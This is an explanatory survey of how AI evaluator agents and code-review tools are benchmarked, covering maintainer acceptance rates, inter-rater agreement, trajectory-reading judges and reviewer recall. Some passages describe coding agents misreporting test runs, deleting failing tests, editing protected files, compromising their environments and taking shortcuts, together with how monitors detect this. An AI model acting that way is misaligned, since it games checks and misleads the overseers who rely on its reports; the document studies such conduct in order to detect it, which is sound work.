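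The maintainers worked on GitHub and reviewed much as they normally would. Automated checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes. For each change, they chose whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

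### The baseline adjustment

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. Yet they rated these changes about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated around 85% of them at 80% or more. METR concludes that acceptance is partly subjective when a change is nearly mergeable. A maintainer may agree that a change is almost ready and still want something different before merging it.

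METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 74% of the issues, the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 40 points before the adjustment and 24 points after it.

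Across the five models, the average gap between the share of attempts that passed the tests and the share that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points before adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, these two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI's attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. An evaluator agent that approved every change that passed the tests would have agreed with the maintainers on only about four in ten of those changes.

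Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should reject. Let g be the share of AI-written changes that are as good as the human ones, and b the probability that a maintainer accepts one of the others. Then:

acceptance rate = 0.68g + b(1 − g)

If b is 0, an acceptance rate of 34% means g is 50%, as in METR's calculation. If b is 10%, g falls to 0.24 / 0.58, or about 41%. Mistaken approvals would therefore make the AI's adjusted figure too high.

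The baseline is also imprecise. With only 47 human-written changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and dividing 34% by those rates gives 62% and 42%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. But METR got similar results when it counted every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a success.

### Why maintainers rejected the changes

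METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.
- **Other code:** the change broke something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was too wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Other:** the maintainer's reason wasn't recorded.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found faults in the core functionality of more of its test-passing changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. An evaluator agent could match the maintainers' overall acceptance rate while rejecting changes for different reasons, so its reasons should also be compared with theirs.

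METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. The models each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and current models may do considerably better. The study covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one way of running the agents. The maintainers reviewed old issues without their usual automated checks. METR also found some sign that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at release.

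The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since one person reviewed all the pytest changes, there's no way to tell how much of pytest's larger gap comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit suggests that such mistakes could be more common, and METR didn't choose its 31 changes at random. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failing changes, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

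### The ceiling on agreement

METR's maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human-written changes that these projects had originally merged. An evaluator agent that perfectly predicted the original merge decisions would have approved all 47, so it would have disagreed with the maintainers on the ones they rejected. Low agreement between an evaluator and one reviewer can therefore come from the reviewer as well as the evaluator.

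Suppose every change has a right verdict, half the changes should pass, and each maintainer reaches the right verdict 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two maintainers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A flawless evaluator would agree with each maintainer 85% of the time. An evaluator could exceed 85% agreement with a maintainer only by making some of the same mistakes.

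The two maintainers have a kappa of 0.49 with each other, and the flawless evaluator has a kappa of 0.70 with either one. Under these assumptions, an evaluator's kappa with one person can be no higher than the square root of the kappa between two people. Google's patch raters had a kappa of 0.307 when they used their own rubrics, which would limit an evaluator to about 0.55.

Real reviews may not have a single right verdict, and maintainers of the same project may share blind spots. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on only 62.4% of the patches. These developers didn't maintain the projects, so they may have missed unwritten requirements even when they all agreed.

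A judge's agreement with people means little unless it is compared with how well people agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tested whether language models held their position under challenge, kappa was 0.405 to 0.469 between an LLM judge and human graders, and 0.395 between two people on the same items. The judge's agreement with people was therefore not poor by comparison, but with only 30 items, it may not really have been higher than the agreement between the two people.

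Collecting more than one human verdict on each change raises the highest agreement an evaluator can be expected to reach. In the example above, a flawless evaluator would agree with the majority of three maintainers about 94% of the time. Changes on which the maintainers split are best kept as a separate group, because labeling them "accept" or "reject" makes the standard look more certain than it is. Changes that pass the tests are also best compared separately, because on those an evaluator agent has to provide information that the tests don't.

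### Writing the standard down first

Maintainers can also set out their requirements before anyone grades a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They marked every grading criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker, and a change passes only if it meets all the blockers.

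The benchmark combines these criteria with tests. If a solution uses different function names or error messages, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem. Another check runs the author agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. The people who wrote each task also tried to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, and wrote a valid alternative to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. Cognition reports 81% fewer misclassified solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, though it was assessing its own benchmark.

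Written criteria still reflect somebody's taste. One FrontierCode task asks for a helper function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but this counts as a blocker under the criteria because a later change to the helper might affect only the first line. Another maintainer might have merged it. FrontierCode also uses a language model to grade the code-quality criteria, so an evaluator agent that agrees with its verdicts may partly be agreeing with another model.

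## How does an evaluator agent assess the way a task was carried out?

Tests and maintainers usually check the finished change. An evaluator agent can also run the changed program to see what it does, and read the trajectory to see how the author agent worked. People call both "assessing execution", but the two methods rely on different evidence and can lead to different verdicts.

In the web shop, running the export would reveal the blank-address crash. The trajectory might reveal problems that leave no trace in the final code, such as the author agent running one test and then reporting that the whole suite had passed, or deleting a failing test and putting it back later.

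An evaluator can usually run the code, but it may not get the trajectory, the record of the steps the author agent took. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of evaluating agents with agents in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. To get trajectories, they had to add their own recording code to three coding agents, and they describe such records as nearly inaccessible in practice. An evaluator that reviews the work of another company's agent may have only the pull request.

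### An evaluator's run, step by step

An evaluator first needs a list of requirements it can check one at a time. Zhuge and colleagues wrote theirs by hand as yes-or-no questions and recorded which requirements depend on others. One of their tasks asks for images with hidden text. The first requirement is a script that generates the images, the second is that the images have the right resolution, and the third is that some contain the word "FUTURE". Dependencies affect the score a lot. One author agent met 43% of requirements when human judges assessed each separately, but 29% when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met.

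The evaluator then finds the relevant files. Zhuge and colleagues' system maps the project's files and how they depend on each other, and a language model selects up to five file paths for each requirement. The evaluator reads those files, which can include images and documents as well as code.

Next, the evaluator runs the program, though the original system had no component for this. That system judged programs by reading them and, when it had a trajectory, by reading what had happened when the author agent ran them. The evaluator in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prepares the input, runs a command and compares the result with the expected output. It can also give a program simulated user input and send any charts the program draws to a model that can read images.

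If there is a trajectory, the evaluator looks for the steps that involve the relevant files. For one author agent, access to the trajectory raised the original evaluator's agreement with people from 83.9% to 86.6%. Long trajectories may need to be shortened. Cutting off the start made no difference for this agent, but cutting off the end, which usually shows the final state of the work, lowered agreement to 82.5%, worse than having no trajectory. Each percentage point is only about four verdicts, so some of these differences could be chance.

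Finally, the evaluator gives each requirement a verdict and cites the evidence. For the web shop, its report might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Orders without an address export correctly | Ran the export on one and got a complete file | Met |
| Orders with a blank address export correctly | Ran the export on one and it crashed | Not met |
| Other orders export as before | Output for 20 ordinary orders is identical before and after | Met |
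| The new test catches the original bug | Ran it on the old code and it passed | Not met |
| The author agent ran the full test suite | The trajectory shows a run of one test file | Not met |

The evaluator needs the trajectory only for the last verdict, and it must base that verdict on the test runner's output rather than on the author agent's messages.

### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

Zhuge and colleagues tested their evaluator on DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. A typical task is to write a program that loads a dataset, trains a model on it and saves a chart of the results. Three author agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. All three ran on GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task.

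Three of the paper's authors graded the results separately. Any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements, depending on the pair and the author agent. The three then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, which became the standard for the AI judges.

The evaluator began with eight components, and the researchers added them one at a time to see which ones helped. On OpenHands' work, the component that gives verdicts agreed with the consensus 65% of the time on its own. Agreement rose to 76% when they added the project map, then to 82% with file reading and 90% with a component that locates the relevant files. OpenAI has also found that access to the repository improves AI review.

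The researchers dropped three other components that didn't help. Code search probably added little because the projects were so small. Planning made the evidence less consistent. A memory of earlier verdicts let one mistake influence the next, which is a good reason to judge each requirement separately. The researchers chose the final design using the same tasks they used to measure its agreement, so the reported score may be slightly too high.

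That final design agreed with the consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for an LLM judge. Before their discussion, the three people averaged 87% agreement with the consensus, even though they later wrote it. A majority vote of the three did better than the evaluator, at 94% to 95%.

Zhuge and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Trajectories contributed little to the main result, raising the evaluator's average agreement from 87.6% to 89.6%.

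Three people spent 86.5 hours on the evaluation, including their long discussions. At the paper's assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would cost $1,297.50. The evaluator agent took about two hours and cost $30.58, roughly 2% of the human figures. The LLM judge cost almost as much, $29.63, but finished in 11 minutes. One person grading alone took about 19 hours, so the evaluator agent needed about a tenth of the time and money of a single reviewer. Few experts work for $15 an hour, so the real saving in money could be much larger.

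### Correcting for unmet requirements

The author agents failed to meet most requirements, which inflates raw agreement. MetaGPT met only 22% of them, so a judge that rejected everything without reading it would have agreed with the consensus on 78%. As Zhuge and colleagues point out, this makes the LLM judge's 84% agreement for MetaGPT less impressive than it sounds.

They don't report kappa, but their agreement rates and the share of requirements each judge passed are enough to estimate it. The table shows the results without trajectories.

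| Author agent | Requirements met | Agreement if every verdict is "not met" | LLM judge: agreement (kappa) | Evaluator agent: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22% | 78% | 84% (0.52) | 89% (0.68) |
| GPT-Pilot | 45% | 55% | 65% (0.25) | 84% (0.68) |
| OpenHands | 43% | 57% | 60% (0.11) | 90% (0.80) |

The evaluator's raw agreement with people was five points higher for MetaGPT than for GPT-Pilot because MetaGPT had more easy rejections. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was the same for both. After this correction, the evaluator still agreed with people more than the LLM judge did. The gap was widest for OpenHands, where the LLM judge passed only 11% of requirements and people passed 43%. The LLM judge probably rejected a lot of good work because it couldn't find the evidence for it.

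The 90% figure has other limits. Two of the three human judges wrote that they had assessed the code without running it, so the evaluator mostly matched people who were also just reading the code. A bug that appears only when the program runs could have escaped everyone. The projects were also tiny, averaging between 11 and 273 lines of saved code, and the author agents built them from scratch, whereas a pull request usually changes a much larger codebase.

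The agents that wrote the code used a model from May 2024, and the balance between passes and failures has since reversed. Fu and colleagues report that Claude Code, a newer coding agent, scores 73% on DevAI. An evaluator judging work of that standard would have most difficulty finding the failures.

Newer models still seem to benefit from tools. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 trajectories from web searches, databases and office software. They replayed each author agent's actions to recreate the final files or database for the judge to inspect. Tools raised the average F1 by 0.13, but only to 0.72. None of the tasks was a code review, so the gain for pull requests could be quite different.

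### General models or a specialist?

Fu and colleagues argue that general-purpose models aren't accurate enough to judge whole projects, because they misread complicated logs and small differences between files. Their benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects and 1,258 criteria. Most criteria involve running a command and checking its output, and the rest use unit tests or compare files. A criterion scores 2 if the program runs and gives the right result, 1 if it runs but gives a wrong result, and 0 if it doesn't run.

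As a remedy, the researchers propose PRDJudge, a small model trained only for this job. A much larger model graded projects from 11 author agents, producing 2,147 records of complete evaluations. The researchers kept the 1,742 in which the larger model's grade matched the human one, then removed those that were too long or in which the model misused the tools. They trained PRDJudge on the remaining 911.

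| Judge | Match with human grades, author agents seen in training | Match with human grades, new author agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three large general models | 90–91% | 87–88% |
| Small model before training | 71% | 55% |
| PRDJudge | 92% | 93% |
| Human annotators | 96% | 96% |

Training clearly helped the small model, but the results don't show that large general models are poor judges. On familiar author agents, PRDJudge beat the best large general model by about one point, or six verdicts out of 513, which could easily be chance. Its lead of nearly five points on new author agents, measured on 605 criteria, was more convincing. Fu and colleagues report only raw agreement, so some of every judge's score may come from common, easy grades.

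An evaluator that runs a program without reading it can get the grade wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 tested a feature for importing spreadsheet data, saw that the log didn't contain the exact text it expected, and gave the feature a 1. The human grade was 2. PRDJudge, which read the requirements and the data template before running the program, also gave the feature a 2. Across all its evaluations, GPT-5.2 spent about 5% of its tool calls on reading files and 29% on running commands.

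PRDBench also makes the evaluator's job easier than it would be in a normal review, because every criterion comes with a command to run and a description of the expected result. When author agents could design their own interfaces and PRDJudge had to adapt the tests to fit, the researchers couldn't tell the author agents' mistakes from PRDJudge's. A pull request rarely comes with ready-made commands for every requirement, so an evaluator reviewing one will often face this harder task.

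### Rules that tests don't check

A program can pass every test and still break the rules of the task. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or complete 20 programming projects, mostly in C++. Tests determined 80% of the score, and a code review determined the rest. In the review, scripts looked for explicit violations, such as the use of a forbidden library, and an LLM judge looked for subtler ones.

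The review found several problems that running the program wouldn't reveal. Some agents changed protected template files, left out required ones or used forbidden parts of the language. Others saved their work locally but never sent it to the shared repository, so their submissions were incomplete. Only the local Git history, the project's record of saved changes, showed that the work existed.

The LLM judge had an accuracy of 0.852 and a kappa of 0.710 against human experts who checked the same submissions for rule violations. These figures imply chance agreement of about 49%, so the judge couldn't have reached that accuracy by giving the same answer every time. Its raw agreement was lower than the DevAI evaluator's 90%, but its kappa was in the same range.

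### Reading long trajectories

Models are good at understanding single steps. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used an LLM judge to label the purpose of each action in a set of coding trajectories. On tasks from SWE-bench, the judge's agreement with three human annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Deciding whether a long series of steps satisfied a requirement is harder, because the evidence may be spread across the whole log.

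Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on this harder task. Each model read a coding trajectory, on average about 49,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and decided whether it satisfied one requirement. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which avoids the problem with DevAI's raw agreement:

balanced accuracy = (share of met requirements recognised + share of unmet requirements recognised) / 2

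A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, close to the 90.5% that human annotators averaged before they settled their disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%. The best score on research reports, which averaged only 7,000 tokens, was 94.7%.

Accuracy also depended on the type of requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% when judging whether the author agent had achieved what the user asked for, but only 72.1% when judging whether it had used its tools properly. To judge tool use, a model may have to check every tool call in the log. In one example, the judge noticed that an agent had correctly refused to reveal a password-like key, but missed that the agent had leaked a secret instruction by citing it in the refusal.

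These requirements were clearer than many that reviewers face, because Peng and colleagues removed any that were subjective, combined several conditions or couldn't be settled from the available evidence. Their results suggest that a current model can check a clear, well-written requirement against a long log nearly as well as a person can.

### SWE-Misbehavior

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks coding agents for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Seven of the checks compare or parse files automatically. For the other four, an LLM judge reads the execution log and decides whether the agent read the right files, followed its instructions, left the computing environment intact and avoided wasting resources.

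Three annotators labelled 200 runs to validate the judges, and the majority label became the standard. The table shows each judge's agreement with that label, with kappa in brackets.

| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the right files | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Followed instructions | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
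| Left the environment intact | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Avoided wasting resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

The researchers conclude that the judges agree strongly with people on the three narrow checks but have trouble judging instruction following. The raw percentages mostly support this, but kappa supports it only for Gemini on file reading. On that check, a judge that always gave the most common answer would have agreed with people about 87% of the time, slightly more often than Claude and DeepSeek did.

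The environment check shows that a high percentage of agreement can mean little when violations are rare. Claude disagreed with the annotators on only four of the 200 runs, but its kappa was below zero. With so few violations, this means that Claude and the annotators never flagged the same run. The annotators therefore found at most three violations, and Claude missed all of them. Gemini's figures imply that it also missed every violation the annotators found and flagged at least 12 runs that they considered fine.

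Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations. When violations are rare, a kappa near zero doesn't prove that the judges were guessing, but the sample also has too few violations to show that a judge can detect them. A better validation would include many more runs with known violations.

One of the paper's main results, that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs, relies on Gemini's verdicts. That figure is for a single combination of agent and model on tasks that involved running or testing code. The finding that OpenHands with GPT-5 altered a function's existing documentation in 59% of code-writing tasks doesn't depend on a judge, because it comes from comparing files.

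The weakness on instruction following probably has two causes. Do and colleagues found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where a judge must track many actions. They also asked the judge for a single verdict on all of a task's requirements. Peng and colleagues asked about one requirement at a time and got much better results, though they used different data and mostly newer models. An evaluator agent that splits the task into requirements before reading the log avoids at least the second problem.

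### What leaves evidence?

An evaluator can detect misconduct only if it leaves a trace somewhere that the evaluator can look.

| Misconduct | Where it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing unrelated code or deleting files | The repository before and after | Compare the files automatically |
| Breaking a project rule | The code or Git history | Use a script for explicit rules and a judge for the rest |
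| Not reading files that the task depends on | Commands in the trajectory | Give a judge a list of those files |
| Installing unneeded software or changing the test setup | Commands in the trajectory | Use a judge, and compare the environment before and after |
| Repeating a failed command over and over | Commands and timings in the trajectory | Count repeats, then ask a judge whether they were reasonable |
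| Copying a fix from the web or the project's history | Searches and downloads in the trajectory | Read the trajectory |
| Reproducing a fix memorised in training | Usually nowhere | No reliable check |

An evaluator may need to interpret even the actions it can see. Installing a package, for example, is a violation only if the task doesn't require it. Do and colleagues therefore told their annotators to count only changes that were unnecessary or unauthorised, and to give the agent the benefit of the doubt when its use of resources was ambiguous. An evaluator needs similar rules and a statement of what the author agent was allowed to do.

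Two judges can read the same log differently when they have no clear threshold. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts and asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 which runs had taken them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. But kappa was only 0.52 on one group of tasks, because the judges disagreed about how good a result had to be to count as more than random noise. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases that also had a clear one, though these cases were chosen mainly because they were difficult.

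A trajectory can also be incomplete. If an agent runs a script that edits files or contacts a website, the log may record only the command that started the script. The evaluator then has to read the script, or compare the files before and after, to find out what the agent did.

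## How many defects do reviewing agents find, and how often are they wrong?

The evaluators in the previous section mostly worked from a list of requirements, but an agent reviewing an ordinary pull request has no such list and must find the problems itself.

To measure how well a reviewing agent finds defects, researchers choose some pull requests and list their known problems in a "golden set". The agent reviews the pull requests without seeing that list. A person, an LLM judge or a test then decides which of the agent's findings match a known problem, and the researchers calculate precision and recall from the counts. Matching is difficult because reviewers rarely describe a bug in the same words. In a web shop, for example, "crashes on an address of only spaces" and "trim the address before checking it" are the same finding.

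### GitHub's ReviewBench

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's benchmark for reviewing agents. It has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*. The mix of languages and repository sizes matches GitHub as a whole, but the researchers deliberately included fewer tiny, single-file changes, which leave a reviewer little to find.

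To build the golden set, GitHub first gathered candidate problems from human reviewers, follow-up code changes, analysis tools and AI models. Follow-up changes are useful because a later fix can reveal a bug that every reviewer missed. GitHub then merged duplicates and assessed each remaining candidate against a shared rubric.

Using several sources gives a fuller list of problems than human comments alone, but it can favour agents that resemble the models that supplied candidates. Suppose one model supplied 40 of the 100 problems in a golden set, and no other source noticed those 40. If that model finds half of them again, it gains 20 percentage points of recall that an equally good reviewer with different strengths might not get. GitHub makes both the benchmark and Copilot, and Copilot's lead would mean less the more of the list came from its own reviewer.

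ReviewBench reports precision, recall and F1 in two versions. The grounded version credits only findings that match the golden set. The augmented version also credits other findings that an AI judge considers valid.

Suppose the golden set lists 8 problems and an agent reports 10 findings. Four match the list, four are real problems missing from the list, and two are wrong. Grounded precision is 4/10, or 0.40, because it counts the four unlisted problems as false alarms. Augmented precision counts them as correct, so it is 8/10, or 0.80. Grounded recall is 4/8, or 0.50. Adding the four unlisted problems to the list gives an augmented recall of 8/12, or 0.67.

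Another agent would add different problems to the list, so its augmented recall would have a different denominator. This is probably why GitHub compares systems mainly by grounded recall and uses the augmented figures to assess each system individually.

Visitors to the leaderboard can also choose how much recall matters relative to precision, using a general form of F1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

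When β is 1, the Fβ score is the ordinary F1, and a higher β gives recall more weight. An agent with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.26 has an F1 of 0.40, but it scores 0.60 when β is 0.5 and 0.30 when β is 2. Changing β can therefore reverse the leaderboard order of an agent that reports few findings and one that reports many, even if their findings stay the same.

Those example figures are close to the leading result. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, queried the leaderboard on 11 October and found that Copilot's "Balanced" reviewer ranked first of 28 entries. It found 26% of the known problems with a precision of 87.8%, meaning that most of its comments were right.

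Agents catch a much larger share of critical bugs. In later tests with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of them, and a pair of models caught slightly more, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Newer models may explain part of the difference from 26%, but severity probably explains more, since a full golden set includes many small problems that a cautious reviewer won't mention.

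Another reason to discount Copilot's first place somewhat is that GitHub used ReviewBench to develop Copilot's current reviewers. The leaderboard's rules also raise scores slightly for everyone. After an agent's first entry, GitHub publishes a new score only if it beats the old one, so a team that submits repeatedly keeps its luckiest result. Each submission runs on the full set three times, which limits the effect.

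### Benchmarks built from human comments

Other researchers have used the comments that people left on real pull requests as the golden set. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 merged pull requests, each with at least two substantive human comments, and left out those where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments. Eight models reviewed 100 of them. When they saw the diff and a short summary but not the rest of the code, they found between 21% and 31% of the problems that people had raised. (The paper's abstract puts the bottom of the range at 15%, but the lowest rate in its results is 21%.)

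An LLM judge sorted every finding into three groups. "Confirmed" findings matched a human comment, "plausible" ones were accurate but didn't match one, and "fabricated" ones made a false claim or referred to code the model hadn't been given. Kumar checked 30 of the judge's labels against the rubric and got a kappa of 0.75. On 127 findings, the first judge and a second judge agreed with a kappa of 0.62.

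Recall was low partly because the models were instructed to aim for four to six findings per pull request. On a pull request where people had left 20 comments, six findings could match at most 30% of them. The models were also old or small by current standards, and none could open files or run anything.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated complete reviewing tools by running tests on code instead of comparing comments. The researchers turned each human comment into a test that failed on the original pull request and passed once the problem was fixed. A tool then reviewed the pull request, and a coding agent revised the code using the tool's comments. The tool got credit for the problem if the revised code passed the test.

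The final benchmark has 234 such tests for 184 pull requests.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Tests passed | Comments per test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 18 |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% | 23 |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 10 |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 7 |

Together, the four tools passed 97 of the tests, or 41.5%. Claude Code passed the most, about 1.6 times as many as Codex, but it wrote four times as many comments. Most of the unmatched comments weren't mistakes. Two people read 92 comments from six of the pull requests and judged 84% useful, which suggests that the tools mostly noticed different things from the human reviewers.

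The human reviewers' listed score is 100% by design, because Zhang and colleagues kept a human comment only if the coding agent could use it to pass the test. Neither they nor Kumar had a second person review the same pull requests from scratch. A second reviewer would also miss some of the first one's points, so the gap between 32% and 100% exaggerates how far the tools are behind people.

The tests could also fail a tool that had found the right problem. In one pull request, the author limited names in a list to 200 characters, and a human reviewer wanted a field with no fixed limit. Claude Code warned about the same limit but suggested raising or documenting it, so its review failed a test that checked for the unlimited type. About 82% of the tests inspected the source code in this way, and the rest ran the program. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38% of the tests that ran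 the program.

A review could occasionally get credit for a problem it hadn't mentioned, because the coding agent might fix that problem while editing nearby code.

### Why one tool scored both 82% and 45%

Greptile reported that the AI reviewer it sells had a recall of 82% on the company's own benchmark, 24 percentage points ahead of the next tool. Augment Code, a competitor, later tested Greptile on the same five repositories and measured its recall at 45%, according to *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* by DeepSource, which also sells code review.

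Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 82% and 45%. Greptile found 41 of the 50 problems in its benchmark, a recall of 82%. With so few data points, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%, but even 69% is far above 45%.

The two companies probably used different golden sets. According to *AI code review benchmarks*, a comparison by another vendor, Qodo, Greptile's benchmark has one target bug in each pull request, while Augment's adds more problems. If Greptile's tool had found the same 41 bugs and none of the additions, a list of 91 problems would have been enough to lower its recall to 45%. Different product versions, settings or matching rules could also have contributed to the difference in recall.

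Both figures could be true, because the 82% measures how often the tool found one chosen bug and the 45% measures how much it found of a longer list. But each company set the rules for a benchmark that included its own tool. Qodo points out that Greptile's and Augment's benchmarks, and a third from Martian, all derive from the same 50 pull requests, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent benchmarks.

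DeepSource notes that a language model inserted the 580 problems in Qodo's own benchmark of 100 pull requests. Inserting bugs produces a more complete list, because the researchers know what they added, but these bugs may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes that developers and author agents really make.

Differences in the golden set also explain much of the wider spread in results. The best single scores are 26% to 32% when the list includes most of what a careful reviewer might raise, about 60% for critical bugs, and 82% for one selected bug per pull request. A recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how minor the listed problems are.

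### What the diff doesn't show

Some bugs are visible in the changed lines. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a change to a Telegram library checked the first item of a keyboard's first row before making sure the rows were lists, so input such as `[1]` would cause a crash. Codex found the bug, as the human reviewer had.

Other bugs depend on code outside the diff. For example, the web shop's fix might leave the address column blank, which looks fine in the diff but breaks a label printer that reads the same file. Kumar grouped pull requests by where the evidence for a problem seemed to be, and scored models with and without extra context in the prompt. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine recall and precision with penalties for false alarms.

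| Where the evidence is | Share of pull requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6: diff, then with added context | DeepSeek V3: diff, then with added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 66% | 0.18, 0.19 | 0.21, 0.19 |
| Elsewhere in the same file | 21% | 0.22, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Other files | 12% | 0.17, 0.13 | 0.12, 0.12 |

With extra context, scores halved for problems that depend on the rest of the file, even though those are the problems it should have helped with most. All eight models also did worse overall with the fullest context than with the diff alone. Kumar attributes this to the models losing track of the changed lines when other code surrounds them, and recommends giving reviewers only the diff.

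That advice probably doesn't apply to evaluator agents. Kumar's prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, so the added material may have left less room for the change itself. His categories are also rough, because he inferred them from where people had attached their comments, and a comment on a changed line can depend on code in another file. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Unlike Kumar's models, which received a fixed selection of code, an agent with that access can look up the one function it needs.

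Access to the codebase can prevent false alarms as well as reveal bugs. Help Net Security reports an example from GitHub in which a reviewer warned that an app might crash when a product was missing, but a file outside the change showed that the app already handled that case.

Some problems aren't visible anywhere in the repository. For example, the shop's staff may want to keep orders without an address out of the export until someone has phoned the customer. An agent that reads every file would still approve a fix that exports those orders, unless somebody had written the rule down.

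The benchmarks provide little evidence of how agents handle such cases, because their designers filter most of them out. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments and discarded more than half before writing any tests, keeping only those that described a specific, verifiable problem. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also means they cover the part of review that is easiest to specify.

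A team can partly fill the gap by testing agents on its own past code reviews. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, did this. LangChain turned trusted reviewers' comments on its own code into tasks because public benchmarks didn't include its internal standards. Its benchmark is unrelated to GitHub's benchmark of the same name. An agent can learn such standards only from its instructions or the code, so a poor score may show that the team needs to write more of them down.

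### False alarms on sound code

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Copilot's leading entry on ReviewBench had a precision of 87.8%, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, people found 84% of the sampled comments useful. The older models in Kumar's study did worse. Fabricated findings ranged from 19% of the total for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B, though he told the models to aim for four to six findings, which may have encouraged them to invent some. *CR-Bench* tested two designs of reviewing agent and also found that they can produce a lot of noise for each useful comment.

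Kumar and Zhang and colleagues chose changes that people had criticised, so they didn't test how agents handle pull requests with nothing wrong. A team's daily work includes many sound changes, so even a low rate of wrongly rejecting them adds up. In the Google study of AI-written patches, Gemini used rubrics that people had edited and rejected 3 of the 44 patches that people considered valid, or about 7%.

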